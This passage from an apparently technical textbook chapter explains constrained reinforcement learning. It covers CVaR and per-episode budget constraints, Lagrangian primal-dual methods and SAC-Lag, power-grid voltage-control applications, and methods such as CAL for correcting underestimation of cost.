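The best ν is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average amount by which those episodes exceed it. In the example with nine episodes at 0 and one at 250, the worst 10 per cent is the single bad episode, so CVaR is 250, ten times the limit. The formula gives the same value with ν = 0, since 25 / 0.1 = 250. Over the worst 20 per cent, CVaR is (250 + 0) / 2 = 125, and over all episodes it is the average, 25.

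The table compares this policy with two others that have the same average. Each row describes ten equally likely episodes.

| Cost per episode | Average | Episodes with any violation | Episodes over 25 | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0, one at 250 | 25 | 10% | 10% | 250 |
| Five at 0, five at 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Ten at 25 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 25 |

Only the first policy, which has the worst episode, satisfies a rule that at most 10 per cent of episodes may contain a violation. Only the last, which violates safety briefly in every episode, satisfies a CVaR limit of 25. The first is safer if one unsafe step can kill someone, and the last is safer if harm grows with exposure, as with heat or radiation.

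CVaR takes more data to estimate than an average, because only ten of every 1,000 episodes are in the worst 1 per cent. Algorithms that learn CVaR therefore estimate the whole distribution of future cost, not just its mean. Even a strict CVaR limit leaves some bad episodes. When Sootla and colleagues used one to approximate a guarantee that no episode would exceed the budget, a significant number still exceeded it.

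### Limits at every step

Some limits apply at each moment and leave nothing to accumulate:

P(c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ_t) = 1 for every step t,

where ξ_t is the most that step t may cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a speed limit that changes along the road. A weaker version limits only the average cost at each step, E[c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_t. With a threshold of 0.025, this would still accept the policy with one episode in ten at 250, provided its unsafe steps were equally likely to fall at any point in the 1,000.

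A limit at every step is stricter than a limit on the total, but it cannot express a budget. For example, a motor that may run hot for a minute but not for an hour needs a limit on the total time it spends hot. A per-step limit also covers only the current step, so the agent can keep to it only by avoiding states where a later violation is inevitable, such as being too close to an obstacle to stop. In practice, designers often enforce per-step limits with a separate check that corrects actions before the agent carries them out.

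### A budget that no episode may exceed

The strictest form of budget applies to every episode:

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1.

Sootla and colleagues turn this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by showing the agent how much of its budget is left. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), adds a number z to the state. It starts at d and changes at each step according to

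z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ.

The agent earns its normal reward while the remaining budget z is zero or more, and a large penalty −n at every step once z is negative. Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent that has had ten unsafe steps sees z = 15. It can learn to take a risky shortcut when z is 15 and avoid it when z is 1, which a policy that sees only the agent's position cannot do.

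Sootla and colleagues proved that Bellman's principle holds again once z is part of the state. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite expected loss also solves the original problem, so it keeps every episode within budget. Training needs a finite penalty n, so the result holds only approximately. The designer must still choose a penalty, although the choice is less delicate. On the double pendulum, results improved as n rose from 0 to 100, and values of 10,000 or more brought back some over-budget episodes, probably for numerical reasons, but the differences were small.

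Because the method changes the environment and leaves the algorithm unchanged, it also works with off-policy learners. On a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues trained five policies with each algorithm and tested each policy 100 times. The method kept every episode within budget when combined with SAC, PPO or TRPO, whereas CPO and the Lagrangian versions of those three algorithms all exceeded it in some episodes. Five hundred episodes without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, so the results support the theory but do not prove that violations never happen. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget. The guarantee applies to the finished policy, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training.

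Discounting is also a problem here. The update rule divides the remaining budget by γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 25 grows to about 3,800 after 500 steps, and the agent has to handle a huge range of values. Sootla and colleagues left cost undiscounted in their experiments with the method. Moghimi and Ávila Pires, who also add the remaining budget to the state, found that a discounted version performed much worse.

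### Which constraints imply others

Wachi and colleagues compared seven formulations by which policies satisfy each one. Two formulations are interchangeable if exactly the same policies satisfy both. One is a conservative approximation of another if every policy that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, the tight limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of a chance constraint.

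Limits at every step can also express budgets. A budget that no episode may exceed is equivalent to requiring that no step's cost exceed the remaining budget. With a budget of 25 and 24.5 already used, the next step may cost at most 0.5. A budget on average cost can likewise be written as a series of limits on the average cost of each step. However, the designer cannot set these limits in advance because they depend on the cost the agent has accumulated so far, so this rewriting is useful mainly for an agent that tracks its budget.

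Some further implications follow directly from the definitions:

| If this holds | then so does this | but the reverse can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is at most d in every episode | CVaR is at most d, for any fraction q | a few episodes may exceed d while the worst fraction still averages less |
| CVaR_q is at most d | average cost is at most d, and at most a fraction q of episodes exceed d | the episodes over d may exceed it by any amount |
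| Average cost is at most d | at most one episode in k has a cost of kd or more | that episode may be frequent enough, with other costs, to push the average over d |

The policy with one episode in ten at 250 is the extreme case of the last row, with k = 10. When d is zero, the first three conditions in the left-hand column are equivalent, because nonnegative costs average zero only if they are all zero, so the choice of form matters only when the operator tolerates some cost.

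Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the same reasoning to express a strict budget as a constraint on an average. They require E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0, where b is the budget. The excess over b is never negative, so its average can be zero only if no episode exceeds b. In practice, their algorithm relaxes this requirement by a small tolerance. In the Goal task, the constraint reduced the share of episodes exceeding the budget of 25 from 36 per cent to 9 per cent, while the return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

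Wachi and colleagues expect stricter constraints to lower reward in general. Consistent with this, a version of the same agent trained for a single budget exceeded that budget in 0.7 per cent of episodes, with a return of 30.1. The form of the constraint also tends to determine when an algorithm can guarantee safety. In their survey, methods that guarantee safety during training mostly use limits at every step, while methods with a cumulative budget usually aim to meet it only after learning converges.

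## Solving the constrained problem from stored experience

With a fixed penalty on cost, the designer has to guess its size before training. Lagrangian relaxation instead adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the cost limit and lowering it once the agent is within the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this technique as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. The standard off-policy version, SAC-Lag, adds a cost critic and an adjustable penalty to SAC.

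### The Lagrangian

The technique combines the return, the cost and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The term in brackets is positive when the policy exceeds the limit d. Take any policy and choose the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy meets the limit, the smallest possible value of L is simply the return J_r, at λ = 0. The policy with the highest L under this worst choice of λ is therefore the best policy that meets the limit:

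max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

In practice it is easier to work in the opposite order: fix λ, find the best policy for it, then adjust λ. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the agent only has to maximise r − λc, as with a fixed penalty. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c(π) − d), so a small step downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trace this alternation, the primal-dual method, to work by Uzawa and colleagues in 1958.

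They also measured how hard it is to find good fixed penalties by trial and error. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, and staying out of lava and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time each. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven runs met it, and many also did well at the task. With the marker and lava requirements, two of 49 runs produced a good policy that met both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did. Each run lasted three million steps, so the last search took about a billion. On a physical machine, every failed run would also have involved violations.

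### A fast action and a slow one

Suppose an agent chooses once between a fast action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and a slow action, with a reward of 6 and no cost. The limit on average cost is 1. If the agent chooses the fast action with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 4p. To stay within the limit, p can be at most 1/4, so the best policy has an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

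The table shows what happens when the agent instead maximises reward minus λ times cost. The last column is the highest value of L for each λ, found by adding λd to the larger of the two penalised rewards.

| λ | Fast action: 10 − 4λ | Slow action | Agent's choice | Highest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | always fast | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | always fast | 8.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | no preference | 7 |
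| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | always slow | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | always slow | 8 |

The lowest value in the last column is 7, at λ = 1, which equals the reward of the best permitted policy. The two orders of optimisation therefore give the same answer, but only because the agent is allowed to choose at random. If it had to pick a single action, its best option within the limit would be the slow action, with a reward of 6, while the lowest value in the last column would still be 7.

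As with the warehouse cart's critical penalty, the fast and slow actions are equally good at λ = 1, so finding that value does not determine the policy. The update rule does not determine it either. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.3 per update while the agent always chooses the fast action and falls by 0.1 while it always chooses the slow one. These changes cancel over a long run only if the agent chooses the fast action in a quarter of the updates. Its average cost is then 1, but each policy has a cost of 4 or 0.

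SAC's entropy bonus removes this abrupt switch. With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the penalised reward in this case and α is the temperature. With α = 0.2, the probability of the fast action is 50 per cent at λ = 1, 25 per cent at about λ = 1.05 and 12 per cent at λ = 1.1. Some value of λ now gives the policy itself the right mixture.

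### What the zero-duality-gap theorem shows

The duality gap is the difference between the answers from the two orders of optimisation. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general. This was not obvious, because return and cost are non-convex functions of the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap.

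Their proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any mixture of two policies' shares, some policy produces that mixture. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, meaning that each equal loosening of the limit adds no more return than the one before. In the example, the best reward is 6 + d until d reaches 4, and 10 from then on. The slope at d = 1 is 1, which is also the right value of λ. The multiplier thus measures how much return the agent would gain, per unit, from a slightly looser limit.

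The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any random policy. If the cost is never negative and the limit is zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a cost below zero. The gap may still be zero then, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, so Paternain and colleagues also bounded the resulting loss. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most

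(B_r + λB_c) × ε / (1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the right multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With both bounds and λ at 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, out of a maximum return of 100. But Paternain and colleagues point out that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance, which makes them less flexible than the bound requires. SAC's usual bell curve has this problem. If the fast and slow actions were two speeds, a single bell curve could not choose the higher speed a quarter of the time and the lower speed otherwise without also choosing speeds in between.

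The primal-dual method provably gets close to the best value if the learner comes close to the best policy for each λ it tries. In a test on a grid with a safe bridge and a shorter, unsafe one, the gap to the best value effectively vanished when a planner solved each round exactly. The gap shrank more slowly when the learner took only one step per round. When the policy was too coarse, the agent could not learn a successful route.

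*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. The fast-and-slow example suggests that this is too optimistic, because even the right multiplier can leave the policy undecided. The theorem also assumes a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent has to allow for a range of transition probabilities and the duality gap is no longer zero. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. The theorem also doesn't limit the cost the agent incurs while it is still searching for λ.

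### SAC-Lag step by step

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) credits the Lagrangian version of SAC to Ha and colleagues (2020). Implementations differ in detail, but a typical one repeats these steps:

1. **Act and store.** The agent samples an action a from its current policy in state s, carries it out, and stores the record (s, a, r, c, s′) in the replay buffer.
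2. **Sample the buffer.** The algorithm draws a random batch of records, which may come from any stage of training. For each record, it samples a next action a′ from the current policy in s′.
3. **Update the reward critics.** The target is y_r = r + γ(min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) − α log π(a′ | s′)), where Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are slowly changing copies of the two reward critics, evaluated at (s′, a′). The loss for each critic is the average of (Q_i(s, a) − y_r)² over the batch.
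4. **Update the cost critic.** The target is y_c = c + γQ̄_c(s′, a′), and the loss is the average of (Q_c(s, a) − y_c)².
5. **Update the actor.** The algorithm samples a fresh action ã from the current policy in each stored state s. The loss is the average of α log π(ã | s) − Q_r(s, ã) + λQ_c(s, ã), where Q_r is the lower of the two reward estimates.
6. **Update the temperature.** The loss is the average of −α(log π(ã | s) + H₀), where H₀ is the desired entropy. This raises α when the policy has become less random than desired.
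7. **Update the multiplier.** The loss is λ(d − average of Q_c(s, ã)), so λ rises when the average predicted cost exceeds the limit, and falls otherwise. It may not go below zero. Because Q_c is a discounted sum, d has to be the converted, discounted limit.
8. **Update the copies.** Each copy moves a small fraction of the way towards its critic.

Suppose a record has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 1, with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2. For the next action, whose log probability is −1, the copies predict future rewards of 12 and 11.5 and a future cost of 3. The targets are then y_r = 0.2 + 0.99 × (11.5 + 0.2) ≈ 11.78 and y_c = 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97.

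Suppose the critics predict a reward of 11.8 and a cost of 4 for one action, and a reward of 11 and a cost of 1 for another. Ignoring entropy, the actor's objective is higher for the first action when λ is 0.2 (11.0 against 10.8) and for the second when λ is 0.5 (9.8 against 10.5). Because reward and cost have separate critics, a change in λ affects the actor immediately, and neither critic has to be retrained.

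The actor is trained to choose actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses SAC-Lag as a baseline, reports an extreme case. The true discounted cost had to be between 0 and 100, but the critic's predictions fell to about −800, and the agent's return collapsed. Setting a floor of zero on the predictions prevented this. A floor does not correct milder underestimates that stay within the permitted range.

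*Action Mapping* sets the cost critic's target using the lowest predicted cost over all next actions, instead of the predicted cost of the action the policy would choose. The critic therefore estimates how safe the agent could still be after an action if it acted as safely as possible from then on. This estimate can be far below the cost the agent will actually incur.

### The buffer contains states the current policy may never visit

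An on-policy method can estimate J_c by averaging the cost of the episodes it has just collected. SAC-Lag usually averages the cost critic's predictions over states from the buffer instead. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024), for example, defines both the objective and the constraint as averages over buffer states. Earlier policies visited many of those states, and the current policy may visit different ones.

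Suppose the critic predicts a future cost of 0 for half of the states in the buffer and 8 for the other half. The average is 4, which is below a limit of 5, so λ falls. If the current policy only encounters states from the second half, its cost is 8 and λ should be rising. With a limit of 3, the same average would make λ rise, even for an agent that only encounters the first half and never incurs a cost. A perfect cost critic would not help, because the predictions are already correct and the error comes from how much weight each state gets in the average.

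The actor update averages over the same states, but the averaging does less harm there. For a given λ, the best action in one state does not depend on how often the agent visits another, so a sufficiently flexible policy can still choose well in every state. The multiplier is a single number shared by all states, so its value does depend on how often the agent visits each one.

One remedy is to average the critic's predictions over starting states only, as *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* does. This matches the definition of J_c, but it relies on the critic's longest-range predictions. With γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps into the episode has a weight of only 0.7 per cent at the start.

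Another remedy is to update λ from the measured cost of recent episodes. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* does this, as does *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in its multi-agent version of SAC-Lag. Errors in the cost critic then don't affect λ directly, although they still affect the actor. But new information arrives only when an episode ends, and by then the policy may have changed.

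### The limit does not cover data collection

Because the constraint applies only to the target policy, nothing in the Lagrangian limits the cost of a different behaviour policy.

In the fast-and-slow example, the best target policy chooses the fast action a quarter of the time. Suppose the agent explores by picking one of the two actions at random on a fifth of its turns. It then chooses the fast action with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so its training cost is 1.2, or 20 per cent above the limit. To reduce training cost to 1, the designer would have to lower the target policy's limit to 0.75, which reduces its reward from 7 to 6.75. This correction requires knowing the cost of exploration in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment lacks that information.

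Plain SAC-Lag acts with the same stochastic policy that it is training, so this source of excess cost is absent unless the designer adds more exploration. But the policy itself can far exceed the cost limit for much of training. In the Goal-task settings of *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, λ starts at zero and stays there for the first 100,000 steps. At 1,000 steps per episode, the agent trains as ordinary SAC, with no penalty on cost, for its first 100 episodes.

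### An early application: voltage control

Power grids were an early test of constrained off-policy learning. In *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to regulate voltages in a distribution network, the part of the grid that delivers electricity to customers. Utilities usually do this with a physical model of the network, but such models can involve millions of connection points and are hard to keep accurate. The agent can learn from operating data instead, without a physical model.

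The agent makes one decision per hour. The state consists of the real and reactive power at each node, the current positions of the control devices and the time. The devices are voltage regulators and tap changers, which adjust voltage in 11 steps between 0.95 and 1.05 times the input voltage, and capacitor banks, which are either on or off. Each action sets the positions of all the devices at once. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, which is $40 per megawatt-hour of electricity lost in the network plus 10 cents for every step a device moves. The safety cost is the number of nodes whose voltage is outside its limits, and the cost limit is zero.

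Their algorithm, constrained soft actor-critic (CSAC), largely follows the same scheme as SAC-Lag. One pair of critics learns r − λc, instead of reward alone as in SAC-Lag, and another pair learns cost. The actor uses only the combined estimate, which must adjust whenever λ changes. The λ update uses predicted cost averaged over buffer states, with a step size 100 times smaller than the policy's. Wang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such a scheme converges to a locally optimal policy that meets the limit. These proofs require, among other things, that λ change ever more slowly relative to the policy and that every local minimum of the cost meet the limit.

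The large number of possible actions was another difficulty. The largest network has four devices with 11 positions and four with two, which makes 11⁴ × 2⁴ = 234,256 combinations. The policy network chooses a position for each device separately, so it needs only 52 outputs. It also treats neighbouring positions as similar, which speeds up learning.

Wang and colleagues used three standard simulated feeders with 4, 34 and 123 nodes. They took demand from a year of hourly smart meter readings from London and set aside ten weeks for testing. The table gives the average weekly operating cost and number of voltage violations in the test weeks. For the learning methods, each figure is an average over five training runs. The operating costs exclude a charge of $1 per violation that they included in some of their totals.

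| Method | 4 nodes: cost / violations | 34 nodes: cost / violations | 123 nodes: cost / violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no penalty | $112.92 / 1,020 | $36.50 / 1,815 | $53.67 / 341 |
| SAC, fixed penalty of $0.10 | $125.49 / 69 | $39.92 / 10.6 | $58.19 / 7.9 |
| SAC, fixed penalty of $1 | $128.03 / 0.27 | $45.31 / 0.58 | $59.10 / 0 |
| CSAC | $126.40 / 0.18 | $42.33 / 0.06 | $57.43 / 0 |
| CPO (on-policy) | $129.67 / 9.6 | $44.44 / 27.3 | $67.76 / 1.1 |
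| Hour-by-hour optimiser | $133.26 / 0 | $44.51 / 0 | $66.99 / 0 |

CSAC nearly eliminated violations, at a lower operating cost than the optimiser. The optimiser had the advantage of knowing the actual demand, but it planned only one hour at a time. An optimiser that planned 24 hours ahead did better than CSAC on the smallest feeder, with a cost of $122.86 and no violations. On the larger feeders, it failed to solve a single planning step within four hours.

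CSAC needed much less data than CPO. On the smallest feeder, it reached stable performance after about 10,000 samples, while CPO needed about 500,000. At one decision per hour, collecting that many samples would take just over one year for CSAC and 57 years for CPO.

The benefit of adjusting λ was smaller. A fixed penalty of $1 gave almost as few violations as CSAC, and CSAC's operating cost was between 1 and 7 per cent lower. This is unsurprising with a limit of zero, because constraint cost is never negative and its average can never fall below the limit. Little therefore pushes λ back down, and it acts much like a fixed penalty, except that it grows during training. CSAC's main advantage is that users don't have to find a penalty that works, such as $1 rather than 10 cents, beforehand.

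Voltage control is also well suited to learning from stored data. Most of the state is demand, taken from meter readings that the agent's actions do not affect. Unlike a robot learning a new route, the agent therefore still encounters states similar to those in its buffer as its policy changes, except for the positions of the devices.

Wang and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would nearly satisfy the constraints at all times, since exploratory actions on a real network could damage equipment. However, the table reports violations from test weeks, not from training. During training, λ started at zero, so violations initially carried no penalty.

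### Later work on power grids

Two later studies also combined SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. *Coordinated Volt/VAR Control in Distribution Networks Considering Demand Response* (2025) updates λ using the largest predicted violation instead of the average. In the earlier example, with predictions of 0 and 8 and a limit of 5, λ would correctly rise because the maximum, 8, exceeds the limit. However, a single exaggerated prediction can make the agent too cautious. On a simulated 33-node feeder, the method kept violations below the threshold throughout training, while SAC often exceeded it, with or without a fixed penalty. On a selected test day, only this method kept every voltage above 0.95. Its safety network predicts only the immediate cost of an action. That may be enough for voltages, which respond at once, but it would miss delayed harm such as a collision several steps away.

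*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System Model Predictive Control* (2026) added solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles to a modified 123-node feeder. Compared with standard SAC, the constrained agent reduced the average voltage violation from 0.0011 to 0.0002 of the nominal voltage and increased net reward by 31 per cent. A constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so the increase must come from something else, such as more effective training or a net reward that penalises violations.

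Both studies trained their agents in simulation, as Wang and colleagues had done. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that training on real equipment is rare and occurs mainly in buildings, where mistakes in heating or cooling do little damage. Work on grids mostly uses simulators or recorded data. They describe Lagrangian relaxation as the field's most common safe method but warn that it cannot guarantee strict compliance with a limit. They consider safe reinforcement learning in general not yet suitable for protective relays, which must respond within milliseconds, or for the most critical dispatch decisions.

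Su and colleagues also list several learned controllers in live use, including ones for gas turbines and for cooling Google's data centres. They describe only one of these, DeepThermal, as explicitly using a safe reinforcement learning technique. It controls combustion in coal-fired power stations and uses Lagrangian relaxation. Its developers avoided the risks of exploration by training it entirely on one to two years of records from the plants' existing operation, and then deployed it at four large plants in China. In tests at three load levels, combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52 per cent within about an hour.

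### Comparisons with on-policy methods

Off-policy methods learn faster than on-policy ones on many benchmark tasks, but a cost limit removes part of that advantage. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used *OmniSafe*, their software library for safe reinforcement learning, to test SAC and PPO without constraints for one million steps on the velocity tasks. They also ran PPO-Lagrangian for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows results for four of the six robots.

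| Robot | SAC, 1 million steps: reward | PPO, 1 million steps: reward | PPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,456 | 4,296 | 3,262 / 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,489 | 3,507 | 2,946 / 3.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,040 | 1,106 | 6,624 / 5.9 |
| Swimmer | 46 | 113 | 65 / 28.0 |

SAC beat PPO on five of the six robots, including the two not shown. But on HalfCheetah, most of SAC's reward comes from running above the speed limit. A constrained version would have to give up that reward, and a fast learner also exceeds the limit sooner, possibly before λ has had time to adjust. On Humanoid, the constrained reward is higher than the reward SAC reached in a tenth of the steps, so learning speed could be an advantage there.

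On-policy methods do not reliably meet the limit either. In the *OmniSafe* results, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each met it on five of the six velocity tasks. On the eight navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on six, in some cases only slightly. Results also vary widely between runs. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the level 1 Button task for the Car robot was 55.5, with a standard deviation of 89.6. So an off-policy method that sometimes exceeds the limit is not necessarily worse than the on-policy ones.

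In the voltage study's direct comparison of constrained methods, the off-policy method needed far less data than CPO and had fewer violations. But the study covers a single application with unusually favourable data.

Software and settings can matter as much as the choice of method. On Ant, PPO scored 4,296, 2,607 and 1,781 in the three libraries that Ji and colleagues compared. SAC reached only 655 on Ant in the tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, but it was the best of the algorithms on that robot in *OmniSafe*. SAC-Lag is similarly sensitive to its learning rates. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* needed different ones for velocity and Goal tasks. When the actor on the level 1 Goal task used the velocity tasks' learning rate, which is 60 times higher, its return fell to about zero. A poor benchmark score for SAC-Lag may therefore result from its settings, especially if the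 benchmark uses the same ones for every task.

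## Estimating future cost without underestimating it

In SAC-Lag, the actor uses the cost critic's predictions to choose actions, and the multiplier λ usually rises or falls with their average. If the predictions are too low, the agent takes actions that are more dangerous than they seem, while the penalty that should discourage them shrinks. Training is more likely to make the predictions too low than too high, a tendency known as underestimation bias.

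### How a preference for low cost distorts the estimates

Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently either 8 or 12, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. If the actor picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 12 only when both are 12, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8, so it averages 9, which is 1 below the true cost. The underestimate grows with the number of actions, and with ten such actions the lowest estimate is almost always 8.

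One-step updates then spread the error, because each target includes the critic's estimate for the next action. If every step adds an underestimate of 1 and γ is 0.99, the estimate ten steps earlier is about 9.5 too low.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out that the actor minimises estimated cost only when λ is above zero. The bias should therefore be strongest when λ is large, which is when the agent most needs to reduce its cost. They also expect the bias to be worse in off-policy learning because much of the replay buffer comes from earlier policies, so the critic has less data on what the current policy would do and makes larger errors to begin with.

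They checked this with SAC-Lag on two tasks: the level 2 Button task for the Point robot, and a velocity task for Hopper, a one-legged robot. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged its discounted cost and compared this average with the critic's prediction. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

On-policy methods can also underestimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for two on-policy methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method, using 1,000 episodes for each measurement. Both consistently underestimated cost in several environments, so fresh data alone does not remove the bias.

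### Why errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward

The reward critic's estimates can be very inaccurate and still be useful if they rank actions correctly. The cost critic's estimates must also be accurate in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit.

In the earlier fast-and-slow example, the fast action has a cost of 4 and the limit is 1, so the best policy chooses the fast action a quarter of the time. If the reward critic estimated both actions' rewards at twice their true values, that policy would still be the best one, and only the right value of λ would change. If the cost critic instead estimated the fast action's cost at half its true value, the agent would choose that action half the time, and the agent's true average cost would be 2, twice the limit.

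If the critic's cost estimates are off by the same amount for every action, the action with the highest penalised value stays the same, so the error affects the actor only through the multiplier λ. For example, if the limit is 10, the true average cost is 12 and the critic predicts 9, λ falls when it should rise, and the next policy is even less safe.

### Taking the larger of two estimates

TD3 guards against overestimating reward by training two critics and using the lower estimate. The obvious counterpart for cost is to use the higher one. In the example with two actions that each cost 10, suppose each action's estimated cost is now the larger of two independent estimates. It is 12 with a probability of three quarters and 8 otherwise. The actor still picks the action with the lower estimated cost, but the average estimate for its choice is now 10.25 instead of 9.

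But if both critics make the same errors, the average goes back to 9. Real critics' errors are partly correlated because they learn from the same data. When Gao and colleagues tried this remedy on the level 1 Goal task with the Point and Car robots, it reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining error to correlation between the two networks.

### CAL's upper bound on cost

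Wu and colleagues developed a more adjustable version of this idea in Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), which builds on SAC. CAL trains between four and six cost critics on the same data. The critics have the same structure and differ only in their random starting weights. Where data is plentiful, training pulls their predictions together. Where it is scarce, they tend to disagree, so their disagreement is a rough measure of ignorance. CAL replaces the single cost estimate with

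Q_UCB(s, a) = mean of the critics' estimates + k × their standard deviation,

where UCB stands for upper confidence bound and k sets the degree of caution.

Suppose four critics predict costs of 8, 9, 11 and 12 for a familiar action, and 4, 8, 12 and 16 for an unfamiliar one. Both means are 10, but the standard deviations are about 1.6 and 4.5. With k = 0.5, the bounds are 10.8 and 12.2, so the actor prefers the familiar action if the rewards are equal. With k = 2, the bounds are 13.2 and 18.9.

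The actor and the multiplier both use this bound. Each critic instead learns from its own one-step target, without the added margin, so the deliberate overestimate does not build up from step to step as the original error does. The drawback is that the critics' targets can still be too low. All the critics evaluate the same actor's choices, and an error they share does not show up in their disagreement.

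### How the augmented Lagrangian reduces over-caution

If the bound is above the true cost, the agent rules out some policies that meet the limit because they appear to exceed it. Lowering k would allow more of these policies but weaken the protection against underestimation. A better solution is to bring the critics' estimates closer together, which requires plenty of data near the policy the agent is converging on. If the policy keeps switching between cautious and reckless behaviour, the data will be spread too widely to achieve this.

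CAL's second part is meant to steady the policy. Let C be the average upper bound on cost, and let ρ be a fixed setting, which Wu and colleagues call c. The actor then maximises

J_r − λ(C − d) − (ρ/2)(C − d)² if λ/ρ > d − C,

and J_r alone otherwise. This is an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool in optimisation that adds a squared penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian. Its effect on the actor is the same as replacing λ with

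λ̃ = max(0, λ + ρ(C − d)).

Suppose the limit is 10, λ is 5 and ρ is 10. If C rises to 11, the weight on cost immediately rises to 15, whereas the ordinary multiplier would take many updates to get there. If C is 9.8, the weight falls to 3, and at 9.5 or below it is zero, so the actor is trained only to maximize reward. The correction pulls the policy back quickly when it exceeds the limit. It also prevents a multiplier that is still high after earlier violations from pushing cost down further than necessary.

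Wu and colleagues proved that, under a standard condition on the constraint, the additional term does not change which policies are locally best. They also proved that if ρ is large enough, the policy and the multiplier settle down near such a policy, meaning that a combined measure of how fast the two are changing keeps falling. The proof treats training as continuous, but real training takes discrete, noisy steps.

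The two parts of CAL depend on each other. Without the upper bound, the squared penalty would hold the policy steady at a true cost that is too high. The policy would keep changing without the squared penalty, and the critics' estimates would keep differing. With both, the agent gathers data around one policy, the critics' estimates converge there, and the range of policies that appear safe expands. On the Button and Hopper tasks, the spread among the critics' estimates shrank towards zero during training, and the upper bound approached the measured cost.

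### What the tests of CAL found

Wu and colleagues varied k and ρ separately. A larger k generally reduced cost in both training and tests, but too large a value also reduced reward. With k = 0, the agent violated the limit far more often, and on two of the three tasks it never learned a policy that met it. With ρ = 0, both reward and cost fluctuated severely. Raising ρ reduced the fluctuations but made reward grow more slowly.

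A more cautious cost estimate did not make up for removing the squared penalty. On the Button and Hopper tasks, full CAL with k = 0.5 had far fewer violations during training than versions that used only the upper bound, with k as high as 2. The number of critics mattered less, although larger ensembles helped on the difficult level 2 Button task for the Car robot.

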